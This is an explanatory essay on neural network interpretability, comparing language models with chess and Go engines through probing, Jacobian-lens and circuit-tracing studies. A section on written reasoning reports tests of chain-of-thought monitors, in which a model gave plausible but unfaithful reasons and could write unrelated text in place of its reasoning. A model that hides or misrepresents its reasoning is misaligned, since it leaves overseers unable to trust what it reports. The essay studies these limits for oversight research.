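Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who later helped lead the toy-model work, proposed in 2019 that readability rises and falls as models become more capable. Evan Hubinger described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), and Olah replied that the account was pretty accurate.

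Very simple models, such as a linear regression, are easy to read. Somewhat stronger ones are harder, and Olah thinks this is because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. As capacity grows further, he expects the concepts to become clearer until the model reaches roughly human ability. His example is InceptionV1, an image classifier that is easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. Beyond human ability, he expects the concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly alien to people.

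The later toy models offer some support for the confused stage. Elhage and colleagues found that when two features tend to occur together and there is room for only one, the network stores a blend of the two. A small chess network might similarly have a single feature for "the king has castled and the pawns in front of it are intact". Guo and colleagues found that the number of features per dimension rises to a peak near the critical width and then falls, which resembles Olah's messy middle. But width is not the same as capability, and nothing in the toy models corresponds to alien concepts.

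If Olah is right, how easy a specialist model is to interpret depends partly on how capable it is. A weak chess network and a superhuman one could both be harder to interpret than one that plays about as well as a strong human player. When a commenter on the post asked where AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely by playing against itself, would fall on the curve, Olah said he could only speculate. He thought it must have abstractions that human players lack, but hoped people could understand them with effort.

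Hubinger was less worried about the drop at the far end of the curve. He suspected that it appears only because the curve assumes a human reader, and that readability might keep rising if AI systems helped.

Daniel Filan, reviewing the post later, found the evidence weak. He argued that even if an image classifier seems to use human-like concepts, it is hard to be confident what those concepts are without knowing how the network builds them. He added that a network could use simple concepts that are still difficult to recover from its weights, just as neuroscientists struggle to find familiar ideas in the wiring of a person's brain. Go programs had already changed how people played, but he knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking inside them. Researchers have since looked for such knowledge, mainly in chess engines.

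### Special cases and the length of an explanation

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, is more pessimistic. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that neural networks are complex systems like the weather, with so many weak interactions that tracing each one does not lead to understanding. He thinks AI researchers should study patterns across many neurons instead of individual circuits, much as meteorologists study the weather without following individual molecules.

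His main argument is that frontier models are too large for a short explanation to capture. Their weights fill terabytes, whereas people can take in only about a paragraph at once, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built a much simpler model in the first place. Any explanation that short must therefore leave out the long tail of cases that no simple rule covers, which is often where the risks are.

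This argument also applies to narrow models, unless their task has a short solution. Hendrycks quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. Spotting pedestrians is a narrow task. Modular addition is also narrow, but the argument doesn't apply to it because a one-line program could replace the whole network.

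Much of Hendrycks's evidence comes from general models. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, did one task, and the parts they identified performed worse when the format changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and Hendrycks notes that they had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. These results show how hard large language models are to interpret, but not whether a specialist model with as many special cases would be equally hard.

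Olah had already rejected the assumption that an explanation must be short. According to Hubinger's post, he imagined translating a network into code that people could read, and accepted that the code might be as long as the entire Linux kernel. Nobody keeps all of the kernel in mind at once, but programmers can understand it one part at a time. Chess endgame manuals similarly follow each general principle with many exceptions, such as the bishop and the edge pawn.

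In the comments, Wei Dai asked whether a "faithful" translation would have to behave identically to the network or only capture its important elements. Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, answered that the translation should be able to replace the network with no effect on final accuracy, and that the team was not interested in approximations. That is a demanding standard, but the rare blunders that matter to an auditor would still barely change an accuracy figure.

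A long explanation also takes a long time to check. Another commenter, Ben Pace, noted that it is typically very hard to make a codebase secure if nobody built security into it from the start. If an explanation of a chess engine were as long as the Linux kernel, an auditor would have a similar problem, even with every line readable.

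## The case that general language models are easier to read than superhuman specialists

Olah expected a network's concepts to become alien to people once its ability passes theirs. How alien they become may depend on the training data. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and the words in it ("bluff", "infection", "capital city") mark out concepts that people find useful. A chess engine that learns by playing against itself is trained only on positions, moves and results, and a protein model may be trained only on amino acid sequences. Such networks could perform very well without using the same concepts as a grandmaster or a biologist. On this argument, a researcher should recognise more of the concepts inside a general model. The model can also produce text about some of its own states, which a chess engine cannot do.

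The argument draws mostly on separate findings, none of which comes from a direct comparison between a language model and a superhuman specialist. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend a related position. They think that language agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly and store their goals as ordinary sentences, help with several problems, including "uninterpretability". But the readable part is the text that the agent stores, and the network that produces the text could be as opaque as before.

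Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that AI has become much better at predicting protein and DNA data, but that people often can't understand the patterns it predicts or learn any biology from them. He thinks interpretability research has begun to help with this.

### Words in the middle layers

Some of the best evidence for a shared vocabulary comes from Anthropic's own researchers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for words that a model is ready to produce but may never write. They start with an activation vector h at some layer and ask how a small change to it would alter the final layer, at that point in the text and at every later point. For small changes the effect is roughly proportional, so a table of numbers called a Jacobian can describe it.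 On any single prompt, the table mixes the model's general tendencies with whatever that prompt happens to call for. The researchers therefore average it over a thousand prompts:

J = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)]

Here h(t) is the activation at position t in the text, h_final(t′) is the final layer's activation at the same or a later position, and E stands for the average. The model already has a fixed table, W, that converts final activations into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Putting the two together gives

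scores = W·norm(J·h)

where norm is a rescaling step. Sorting the scores produces a short list of words, and each word also gets its own direction at each layer. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens. It works like a large set of linear probes that nobody had to train on labelled examples, except that it picks out directions by their effect on the output.

In one example, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a protein's raw sequence, and words for the protein's biological function appeared in the list at intermediate layers. A network trained only on protein sequences might represent the same function, but its vocabulary would contain no word for it.

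Another prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the list at intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model used it, the researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activation contained, exchanged the two amounts and left everything else alone. If the amounts were 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the new activation would be

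h′ = h − 0.8·v(spider) + 0.8·v(ant)

where each v is a word's direction. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. The team repeated the test on 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the answer that fitted the substitute in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and on the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers directly. If the "spider" direction had worked only because it had some of the answer "8" mixed into it, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

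Swaps were less reliable when the team tried one substitution across many kinds of question. For example, replacing "France" with "China" should change the capital, the language and the continent that the model names. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps failed more often when the original word's direction had been weakly active.

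### How much of the model the words cover

The word directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, but they had a large effect on the model's answers when a task needed an intermediate step. The researchers built a second representation of each unstated concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They then split it into a part that the word directions could express and a remainder. Swapping the first part, which held roughly 10% to 15% of the variation, changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers also held the word directions fixed.

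Other tasks hardly used the words. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was in the list of words both times, so someone who correctly read from the list what the model represented could still have been wrong about what was guiding the continuation.

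The relevant word was sometimes missing from the list. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared there. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the list, and swapping them changed the answer.

The team also removed the ten most active word directions at each position. Even the heaviest version of this removal barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions, but it cut accuracy on questions with an intermediate step to nearly zero.

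Gurnee and colleagues report other limits. The lens has directions only for single vocabulary entries, which are words or fragments of words, so "prompt injection" shows up as two items. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and in roughly the first third of the layers nearly all of them are unreadable. The team does not claim that the lens is enough to monitor a model for bad behaviour, because a harmful habit that training had made automatic might bypass the words, as the Spanish continuation did.

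The main results concern Anthropic's own models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, reproduced a small example on one of them in its write-up *J-Space*. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) examined the paper's comparison with theories of consciousness, and Anthropic's team changed its report partly in response to their questions.

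### Labels written by another model

Unlike the lens, which gives a word immediately, a sparse autoencoder finds features that have no names. According to Amodei, Anthropic found more than 30 million of them in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. A person labelling one a minute for eight hours every day would need about 170 years. Anthropic instead uses an AI system to examine the features and describe them in ordinary language, a process called automated interpretability. The concepts can be quite subtle, such as Amodei's example of "genres of music that express discontent".

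A general language model's features should be easier to label because the system that writes the labels learned from much the same text and so shares its vocabulary. By contrast, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models still struggle to describe a chess network's features reliably, even when given the board position and the squares where a feature is active.

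But labels for a language model's features are harder to check, because nobody can write a rule that identifies discontented music the way Lin and colleagues wrote rules for some of their chess labels. Amodei gives no figure for how often the automatic labels are right, and even a random direction can receive a plausible label.

The list is also far from complete. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them. That would be far too few for an auditor who has to rule out dangerous features.

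### Tracing a circuit in Claude

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers began to connect features into circuits, using diagrams that estimate how much each feature contributes to later ones on a given prompt. In an example Amodei describes, someone asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin". Other circuits show that the model chooses a rhyme before it writes the line ending in it, and that it uses the same concepts in different languages.

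These traces come closer to explaining a decision than a list of labels does, because they include the steps between the question and the answer. A reader can follow the Dallas example without special training because each step is a fact that people already know. Familiar feature names make each circuit easier to read, but they don't reduce the number of circuits. By Amodei's account, researchers had found only a small number, by hand, and he expects a model to contain millions that interact in complex ways.

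### Written reasoning and its gaps

A language model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, in a "chain of thought" that people can read without special tools. A chess engine's closest equivalent is a list of the moves it examined, without reasons. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper whose co-authors included several OpenAI researchers described the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

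One weakness is that the text may leave out what produced the answer. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Claude wrote only the sentence, but the lens detected "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra performs a task and a second model, the monitor, reads its chain of thought and answers a question about what Astra did. The researchers then compare the monitor's answer with the known answer. In some tests, they introduce a change, such as a hint, and ask the monitor whether it influenced Astra's answer. In others, they ask which steps Astra took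 or whether it cheated on a programming task. The score depends on both how often the monitor detects a behavior that occurred and how often it correctly reports that the behavior did not occur.

Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's chains of thought being shorter, less informative, and sometimes empty. When the two models wrote equally long chains, the gap mostly closed, but it remained in some cases. In a test involving patients' opinions in health questions, a change the researchers made shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of the change. A reader would have come away with a clear but false explanation. Astra's final answers in the same test acknowledged the change more often than its predecessor's did, so a monitor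 that saw only the final answers did better on Astra than on the predecessor.

OpenAI also measured how well its models follow instructions about the form and content of their reasoning. Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of chains of thought that were 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or word fragments) long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one case the researchers asked which official had a certain nickname and told the models to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

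Answering that question took little more than recall. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning for harder tasks inside unrelated text, and suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. The experiments on Claude fit this. Removing the word directions harmed Claude's performance on maths problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because some of the reasoning then took place in the text.

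Developers' design choices could still make written reasoning less useful. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, in which activations can pass through the same layers more than once before the model produces its next word. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Such models could still have learned every concept they use from human text.

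### From a label to an explanation

Human vocabulary helps most with finding meaningful features, as the Jacobian lens illustrates. The lens describes an activation by the outputs it tends to produce. Because a language model's outputs are words, the description can name concepts. The same calculation on a chess network would give a ranking of moves. That might be informative, but a move such as "knight to e5" is the decision a researcher wants to explain, and a reason such as "the bishop is pinned" would never appear in the list.

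Words help explain a single decision when it depends on a short chain of familiar facts, as in the spider and Dallas examples. For a harder decision, a researcher would also need to know how the model weighed the concepts against each other, which a list of concepts doesn't show. The Spanish passage shows that even a correctly labelled concept may play no part in the behaviour being explained. Some concepts in chess networks can be labelled too, since players have names for much of what matters on a board, but earlier studies have also found concepts in these networks that are specific to the machine.

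A shared vocabulary helps little in explaining the whole network. Most of the variation in a language model's activations lies outside the word directions, and many ordinary tasks don't depend on those directions. A general model also has far more behaviours to explain than a chess engine.

The comparison may also change as language models surpass people in more fields. The word directions were already present and in use in a version of Claude that had not yet gone through the later stages of training, which suggests that human text is enough to produce them. But OpenAI trains its reasoning models further by reinforcement learning, which rewards success much as self-play does in chess. The concepts this training adds may not have names. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the readable part of a model changes as models grow.

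## Human and non-human concepts in chess and Go engines

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It became stronger than any human at all three without ever seeing a human game. If networks pick up human concepts only from human data, AlphaZero should contain few of them, and chess theory would be little help in interpreting it.

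AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. The network takes a position and gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search program plays out lines of moves, running the network on each new position, and uses the results to choose a move. AlphaZero's superhuman strength comes from this combination, but the research described here mostly examines the network alone.

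### Scoring a chess concept

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, treated a concept as any rule that turns a position into a number. "Has both bishops" gives 1 or 0, while "mobility" scores how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. They took many of their rules from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers wrote its evaluation of positions by hand, and added 116 of their own for features such as pins, forks and pawn structure. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion.

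The network has 20 layers, each with 16,384 activations (256 for every square of the board). The researchers drew positions from 100,000 recorded human games and computed both the concept scores and the activations. For each concept, they then trained a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions by minimising

average of (w·z + b − c)² + λ·(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |b|)

Here z is the activation vector, c is the true value of the concept and b is the probe's constant. The λ term pushes most of the probe's coefficients to zero, because a probe with thousands of coefficients could otherwise fit chance patterns in its training data. For yes-or-no concepts, they also mapped the probe's output to a range from 0 to 1.

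They tested each probe on 30,000 positions it had not seen. For numerical concepts, they used r², the share of the variation that the probe predicts. Suppose three positions have true scores of −2, 0 and 2, and the probe predicts −1, 0 and 1. The probe's squared errors add up to 2, the squared distances of the true scores from their average add up to 8, and r² is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1.

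They repeated this for every layer and for many saved copies of the network across a million training steps, which showed when each concept appeared and at what depth. As controls, they trained probes on the raw board, and probes to predict random numbers instead of a concept. The raw board already contains every fact about the position, so a good probe score means that the network has put a fact into a form that a simple sum can extract.

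### What the probes found in AlphaZero

Probes found many human concepts in the network. The probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation, which combines factors such as pawn structure and king safety, reached an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. Probes also did well at detecting whether the opponent could capture the queen or threatened checkmate. A second training run produced much the same results. The network apparently learned these concepts from just the rules of chess and a lot of practice, which counts against the idea that a network needs human text to form human concepts.

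The concepts also appeared in a believable order. Most scores began to rise after about 32,000 training steps. When the researchers predicted the network's estimate of the result from the pieces on the board, the piece values settled close to those that beginners learn. Material mattered first, and king safety and mobility later. Before seeing these measurements, Kramnik looked at games between successive versions of the program. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it understood material better, and that the next improvement came from king safety.

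Other concepts were hard to read. The number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop scored low at every layer, and a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. Pawn concepts were overrepresented among those that scored poorly. The researchers suspect that the penalty in their probes may partly explain this, because there are usually more pawns than other pieces, so information about them may be spread over more activations.

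Linear probes also predicted "Threats", a broad Stockfish score, fairly badly, although they detected specific threats easily. Stockfish's score includes a judgement of how much each threat is worth, and AlphaZero may weigh threats differently. For some scores, including the one for the difference in material, the probes' accuracy rose in the early layers and then fell steeply. The network may use this information and then discard it, or store it later in a form that a linear probe cannot read. A researcher who examined only the last layer would have missed this information.

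McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation made its largest errors. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore a capture in progress because its search plays the exchange to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the coming capture into account. The probe's score was therefore imperfect partly because the network had learned something slightly different from Stockfish's evaluation.

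The researchers also tried a method without labels. They compressed each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns, or factors, 720 in total across the network. They could recognise some, such as one showing where diagonal moves were possible and another counting how many enemy pieces could reach each square. Most of the factors in the later layers, nearest to the choice of move, remained unexplained.

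### What a high score leaves open

McGrath and colleagues caution that no value of r² proves a concept is present. A probe may instead have detected something correlated with the concept, and testing it on new positions will not reveal this if the two still occur together there.

It is hard to change one concept in a chess position without changing others. For example, if the opponent's queen is pinned to its king, a researcher cannot remove the possibility of capturing the queen without changing other facts about the position, such as whether the king is in check. Changing the network's activations instead avoids this problem, but carries the usual risk of putting the network into an unnatural state.

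The scores also don't measure how much of the network players' vocabulary covers. A score of 1 for king safety means that the network contains everything in that concept, whatever else it contains. Five hundred perfectly readable concepts would pick out at most 500 directions in a 16,384-dimensional space. Those directions might be the ones that matter most for choosing a move, but the scores cannot show whether they are.

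The choice of positions also limits the result. Using human games gave every version of the network the same test positions, which kept the comparison fair. But it meant applying the probes to the kinds of position people reach, where human concepts are most likely to fit.

### Go players' own words

Chess programmers have turned much of chess theory into code. Go theory is harder to code because players rely on terms, such as *sente* (roughly, having the initiative), that can't easily be defined as rules. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used players' written comments as labels instead of rules. They collected about 10,000 games that volunteer reviewers had annotated for weaker players. The games on full-sized boards had 458,182 comments.

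For each of the 30 most common Go terms, they trained probes on the activations of two networks to predict whether the comment on a position contained the term. One network had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and played like a decent amateur. The other, ELF OpenGo, was trained by reinforcement learning, much as AlphaGo Zero was, and was far stronger.

Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random position whose comment includes the word above a random position whose comment does not. Random guessing would score 0.5. *Pincer*, an attack on a stone approaching a corner, scored 0.91 in both networks. *Atari*, a threat to capture, scored 0.69 in the weaker network and 0.73 in the stronger one. *Force* scored only 0.58, perhaps because people also use the word in its everyday sense.

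These scores understate what the networks represent, because reviewers often leave out an obvious *atari* or discuss a pattern that might have arisen but didn't. When Tomlin and colleagues wrote rules for four patterns and labelled the positions from the board itself, the average score was 0.96 for the weaker network and 0.98 for the stronger one, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 when the labels came from the reviewers' words. No such rule exists for a vaguer concept like *sente*, so a middling score there could be due to either the network or the reviewers' comments.

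The Go result also bears on Olah's conjecture that concepts become alien as ability passes the human level. The two networks' scores for individual words had a correlation of 0.97, and most were slightly higher in the stronger network, so the familiar concepts had not disappeared in the stronger one. But if nearly the same words can be read from an amateur-level network and a far stronger one, the words do little to explain the difference in strength. The comparison is rough, since the networks also differed in design and in the information they received about the board. Tomlin and colleagues do not claim that either network uses the concepts to choose its moves.

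### Having a concept and using it

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tried to separate what a network represents from what it can do. They studied an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells on a board, each trying to build a chain between two opposite edges. Players have names for useful patterns, the simplest of which is the bridge, where two of a player's pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other to connect the pieces.

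For each of nine patterns, the researchers generated 2,500 boards and trained probes to distinguish boards with the pattern from boards where its pieces had been scattered. They then rearranged the cells of every board in the same way and trained new probes. The rearranged boards contain the same information, but the pattern no longer means anything in Hex. If a probe scored 90% on real boards and 65% on rearranged ones, the network would get credit for only the 25-point difference. This avoids crediting the network with a pattern that the probe learned to recognise by itself.

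To test whether the program used the patterns, they built 100 boards for each one on which the program had to respond correctly or lose. With the bridge, for example, the opponent filled one of the two cells and the program had to fill the other. By the end of training, the program passed these tests for all the patterns that help the player who has them, and the probes could detect these patterns in its network.

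The program passed the tests with its search switched on before the network could pass them alone. In AlphaZero's method, the network trains to predict the moves that the search prefers, so the search can find a good idea before the network learns it. Someone who inspected only the network partway through training could therefore conclude that the program lacked a concept it was already using to win.

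Even with both kinds of test, Lovering and colleagues found only a match between representing a pattern and using it. They did not show that the network misplayed the particular bridges it failed to recognise. All their tests of use also required the program to stop an opponent who was about to win, so it might pass by recognising the danger without recognising the particular pattern. They note, however, that the program did better on some patterns than others, which a single general skill would not explain.

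### Stone patterns that puzzled professionals

The studies described so far started with concepts people already had. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, started with the network and asked professional players to interpret the result. They studied the part of the network that estimates White's chance p of winning in KataGo, an open-source program that has beaten top players. They converted p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when the sides are level and positive when White is ahead.

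They then removed stones from the board and watched the estimate change. For two stones A and B, the effect of having them together is

I(A, B) = v(A and B) − v(A alone) − v(B alone) + v(neither)

where v is the log-odds. If the four values were 1.0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0, the pair would add 0.5 beyond what its stones contribute separately. The same idea extends to larger groups, but the number of groups doubles with each stone, so the researchers chose ten stones per position and treated the rest as fixed. That gives 1,024 groups. Over 90% of them had little effect, and the others could closely reproduce the network's estimates.

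Even so, 100 to 250 patterns remained for each position, too many to teach anyone. So the team looked for sets of stones that recurred across patterns and worked out how much each set contributed. The professionals recognised many of the results. In one position, adding a certain white stone to a white group made the group worth less, and the professionals agreed that the move was a waste.

Others made no sense to the professionals. In one game, they could not explain why a set of four stones favoured White by 1.34 while a set that shared three of those stones favoured Black by 1.71. Taken alone, the first set would multiply White's odds of winning by almost 4, and the second would divide them by more than 5.

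These sets are candidates for non-human concepts, meaning patterns that a network uses but experts have no established name or idea for. But the odd results could also come from the method, because removing stones at random creates boards that would never arise in a game, and KataGo's estimates there may not reflect how it judges normal positions. The professionals were also co-authors, and nobody tested whether the strange patterns helped anyone play better. This work would not answer Daniel Filan's complaint that no one had learned anything new about Go by looking inside a network.

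### Searching for concepts that players lack

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract new concepts from AlphaZero's chess network and teach them to people. Several of them had worked on the earlier study of human concepts in AlphaZero.

The researchers first looked for evidence that there were non-human concepts to find. They ran human games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and arranged the activations from each in a large table. The rank of a table is the number of independent directions needed to rebuild all its rows. For example, if a layer had three activations and the third was always zero, two directions would be enough, so the rank would be at most 2. The table from AlphaZero's games had the higher rank, so its play involved directions that human play did not. This suggests that AlphaZero uses concepts absent from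 human play, though a wider variety of positions could also raise the rank without involving any new concept.

The next step was to find individual concepts. In a given position, AlphaZero's search prefers one line of moves to others that it has considered. Schut and colleagues looked for a vector v that could tell them apart:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation vector after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the one after t moves of a rejected line. In practice, the inequality must require some positive gap, because otherwise v = 0 would satisfy it. Minimising the sum favours vectors with few nonzero entries. For example, if z⁺ is (2, 1) and z⁻ is (1, 1), both (1, 0) and (1, 5) separate them, but the method picks (1, 0) because the second entry doesn't help separate them. The problem is convex, so any solution that small changes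 cannot improve is the best one overall.

This step uses no human labels, which is its advantage over a probe. However, a layer has thousands of activations, so some vector will nearly always fit a few comparisons between lines. Many of the vectors found this way could therefore be meaningless, so the researchers applied two filters.

The first test is whether a concept can be taught. The researchers took a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet choose the right moves in positions where the concept applied strongly. They trained it to imitate the finished network on some of these positions and tested it on others. A concept passed if this training helped the student more than training on unrelated positions did. If a vector had fitted a few lines of play by accident, training on its positions should not help the student with new ones.

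The second filter tests whether a concept is new. Schut and colleagues extracted the main directions from the human games and from AlphaZero's games, and checked which set could rebuild the concept vector more accurately. Suppose the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8). If the main human direction is (1, 0), the closest match is (0.6, 0), with a squared error of 0.64. If AlphaZero's main direction is (0, 1), the closest match is (0, 0.8), with a squared error of 0.36. AlphaZero's error is smaller, so the concept counts as new. They repeated the comparison with growing numbers of directions.

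A concept counts as novel here if it is rarer in human games, but players may already understand it and avoid it because it is risky or takes too much calculation to make work. The teaching filter is also biased, because it keeps concepts that an earlier version of the same program could learn from a modest number of examples. It would have removed any that were too intricate to teach this way before a person saw them.

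### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested the surviving concepts on four top grandmasters (the highest title in chess). The players first looked for the best continuation in positions that exemplified a concept. They then saw the lines AlphaZero preferred in those positions, and finally tried to solve new positions based on the same concepts. The researchers counted an answer as right if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

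All four players scored higher on the later positions than on the earlier ones, but they did not solve all of them. The researchers conclude that AlphaZero may hold knowledge beyond what people know about chess but "not beyond human grasp". The paper's later version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares the search for such knowledge to finding a needle in a haystack. The statement that accompanied its publication in the journal PNAS, reproduced in New Savanna's blog post *Humans learn new chess concepts from AlphaZero* (2025), calls the result "machine-unique knowledge".

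Four players is a small sample, and each could study only a few positions, so a handful of lucky or unlucky answers would noticeably change a player's score. The players may also have improved without learning any particular concept. After seeing several of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might expect surprising moves in this kind of test and look harder for them. To rule this out, researchers would need other grandmasters to study AlphaZero's lines for unrelated positions first, which is hard to arrange when so few people are qualified to take part.

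The players also never received an explanation in words. The method produces a vector, a set of example positions and the moves that AlphaZero would play in them. A grandmaster can learn from examples without being able to say what they have in common, so people may learn a concept from the machine that still has no name. An auditor would then have little to put in a list of checks, and could not count on automatic labels, which Lin and colleagues found unreliable for chess.

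### How much the names cover

The two studies of AlphaZero's chess network are more compatible than their conclusions might suggest. McGrath and colleagues found a great deal of human theory in the network, and Schut and colleagues found evidence that it also holds concepts outside that theory. The evidence for familiar concepts is much stronger, since it covers well over a hundred concepts, tens of thousands of test positions for each, and a second training run. The evidence for unfamiliar concepts depends on results from only four people and on a measure of novelty that could count rare ideas as unknown.

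Neither study measured how large the unfamiliar part is. The unexplained factors in AlphaZero's later layers are not a reliable estimate, because McGrath and colleagues give other reasons why a factor may be unreadable. They may have split the activations into the wrong number of factors, for instance, or wrongly assumed that an activation tied to a square describes what is happening around that square. A factor might also combine several ordinary ideas in a way that makes sense only to someone who understands the layers before it.

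Researchers could measure this more directly by keeping only the part of each activation that named concepts can express, removing the rest, and seeing how much worse the network plays. This would resemble the test that Gurnee and colleagues ran on Claude's word directions, with the result measured in playing strength, a scale chess players understand. A small drop would mean that players' vocabulary covers most of what the network uses to choose its moves, even if thousands of its directions have no name.

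## How far a chess or Go engine's choice of move can be traced

Knowing which concepts a network represents does not explain the moves it chooses. To explain a move, a researcher has to trace the computation from the board to the output, altering intermediate steps to test their effect. The most detailed attempts concern one Go network and two versions of a chess network, all of which play strongly but are far smaller than a frontier language model. Most of this work leaves out the search program, so even a complete account of the network would explain only part of the engine's choice.

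### Ladders in Leela Zero

Leela Zero is an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero. Its largest network has 47 million weights in 40 blocks of layers. Each block outputs 256 channels, each a grid with one number for every point on the board. Because a block adds its output to what it received, a channel can keep the same meaning through much of the network. Some channels hold one player's stones throughout the network. Researchers who examined the network in 2023 found that channel 166 looked like a map of the best moves, faintly recognisable even after the first block.

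The researchers found a quirk by reading the weights of the final step, which turns channels into move probabilities. Outside testing would probably have missed it. The network uses the top edge of the board to store information about passing, but activity in the third row from the bottom also adds a little to the score for a pass. The researchers predicted that the network would be more likely to pass when the best moves lay in that row than when the same position was rotated, although rotation makes no difference in Go. They built such a position, and the probability of passing was two to three times higher than in the rotated version.

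They then tried to trace a decision about a ladder, a chase across the board. The attacker threatens to capture a stone, the defender extends, and the attacker threatens again, until the staircase-shaped chain of stones reaches the edge and the defender loses all of it. If the defender already has a stone in the path (a ladder breaker), the chain escapes. So the attacker has to consider a point that may be far away.

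The researchers made 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether there was a breaker. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the network's probability for continuing the ladder was 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. They then copied activations from the run with the breaker into the run without it, and measured how much of the drop each copy reproduced:

effect = (log p_patched − log p_without) / (log p_with − log p_without)

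An effect of 0% means that the copied activations made no difference, and 100% means that they did as much as the stone itself. Copying channel 118 in the first five blocks, which is only 1,805 numbers, had an effect of 79.9%, compared with 15.7% for the next most important channel. Information can travel at most two points per block in this design, so channel 118 responds to the breaker about as early as it could.

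The rest of the path was much harder to describe. When the researchers moved a stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the network's move probabilities changed completely but channel 118 looked almost the same, so something else must recognise the ladder. They identified 154 combinations of block and channel that help to form the signal in channel 118, but together these reproduced only 31.5% of the effect. Later in the network the effect spreads across many channels, and 152 of the 256 had an effect of 1% or more. The researchers decided against listing the whole circuit because they would have had to search 10,240 combinations, and the resulting list would have been too long to explain much.

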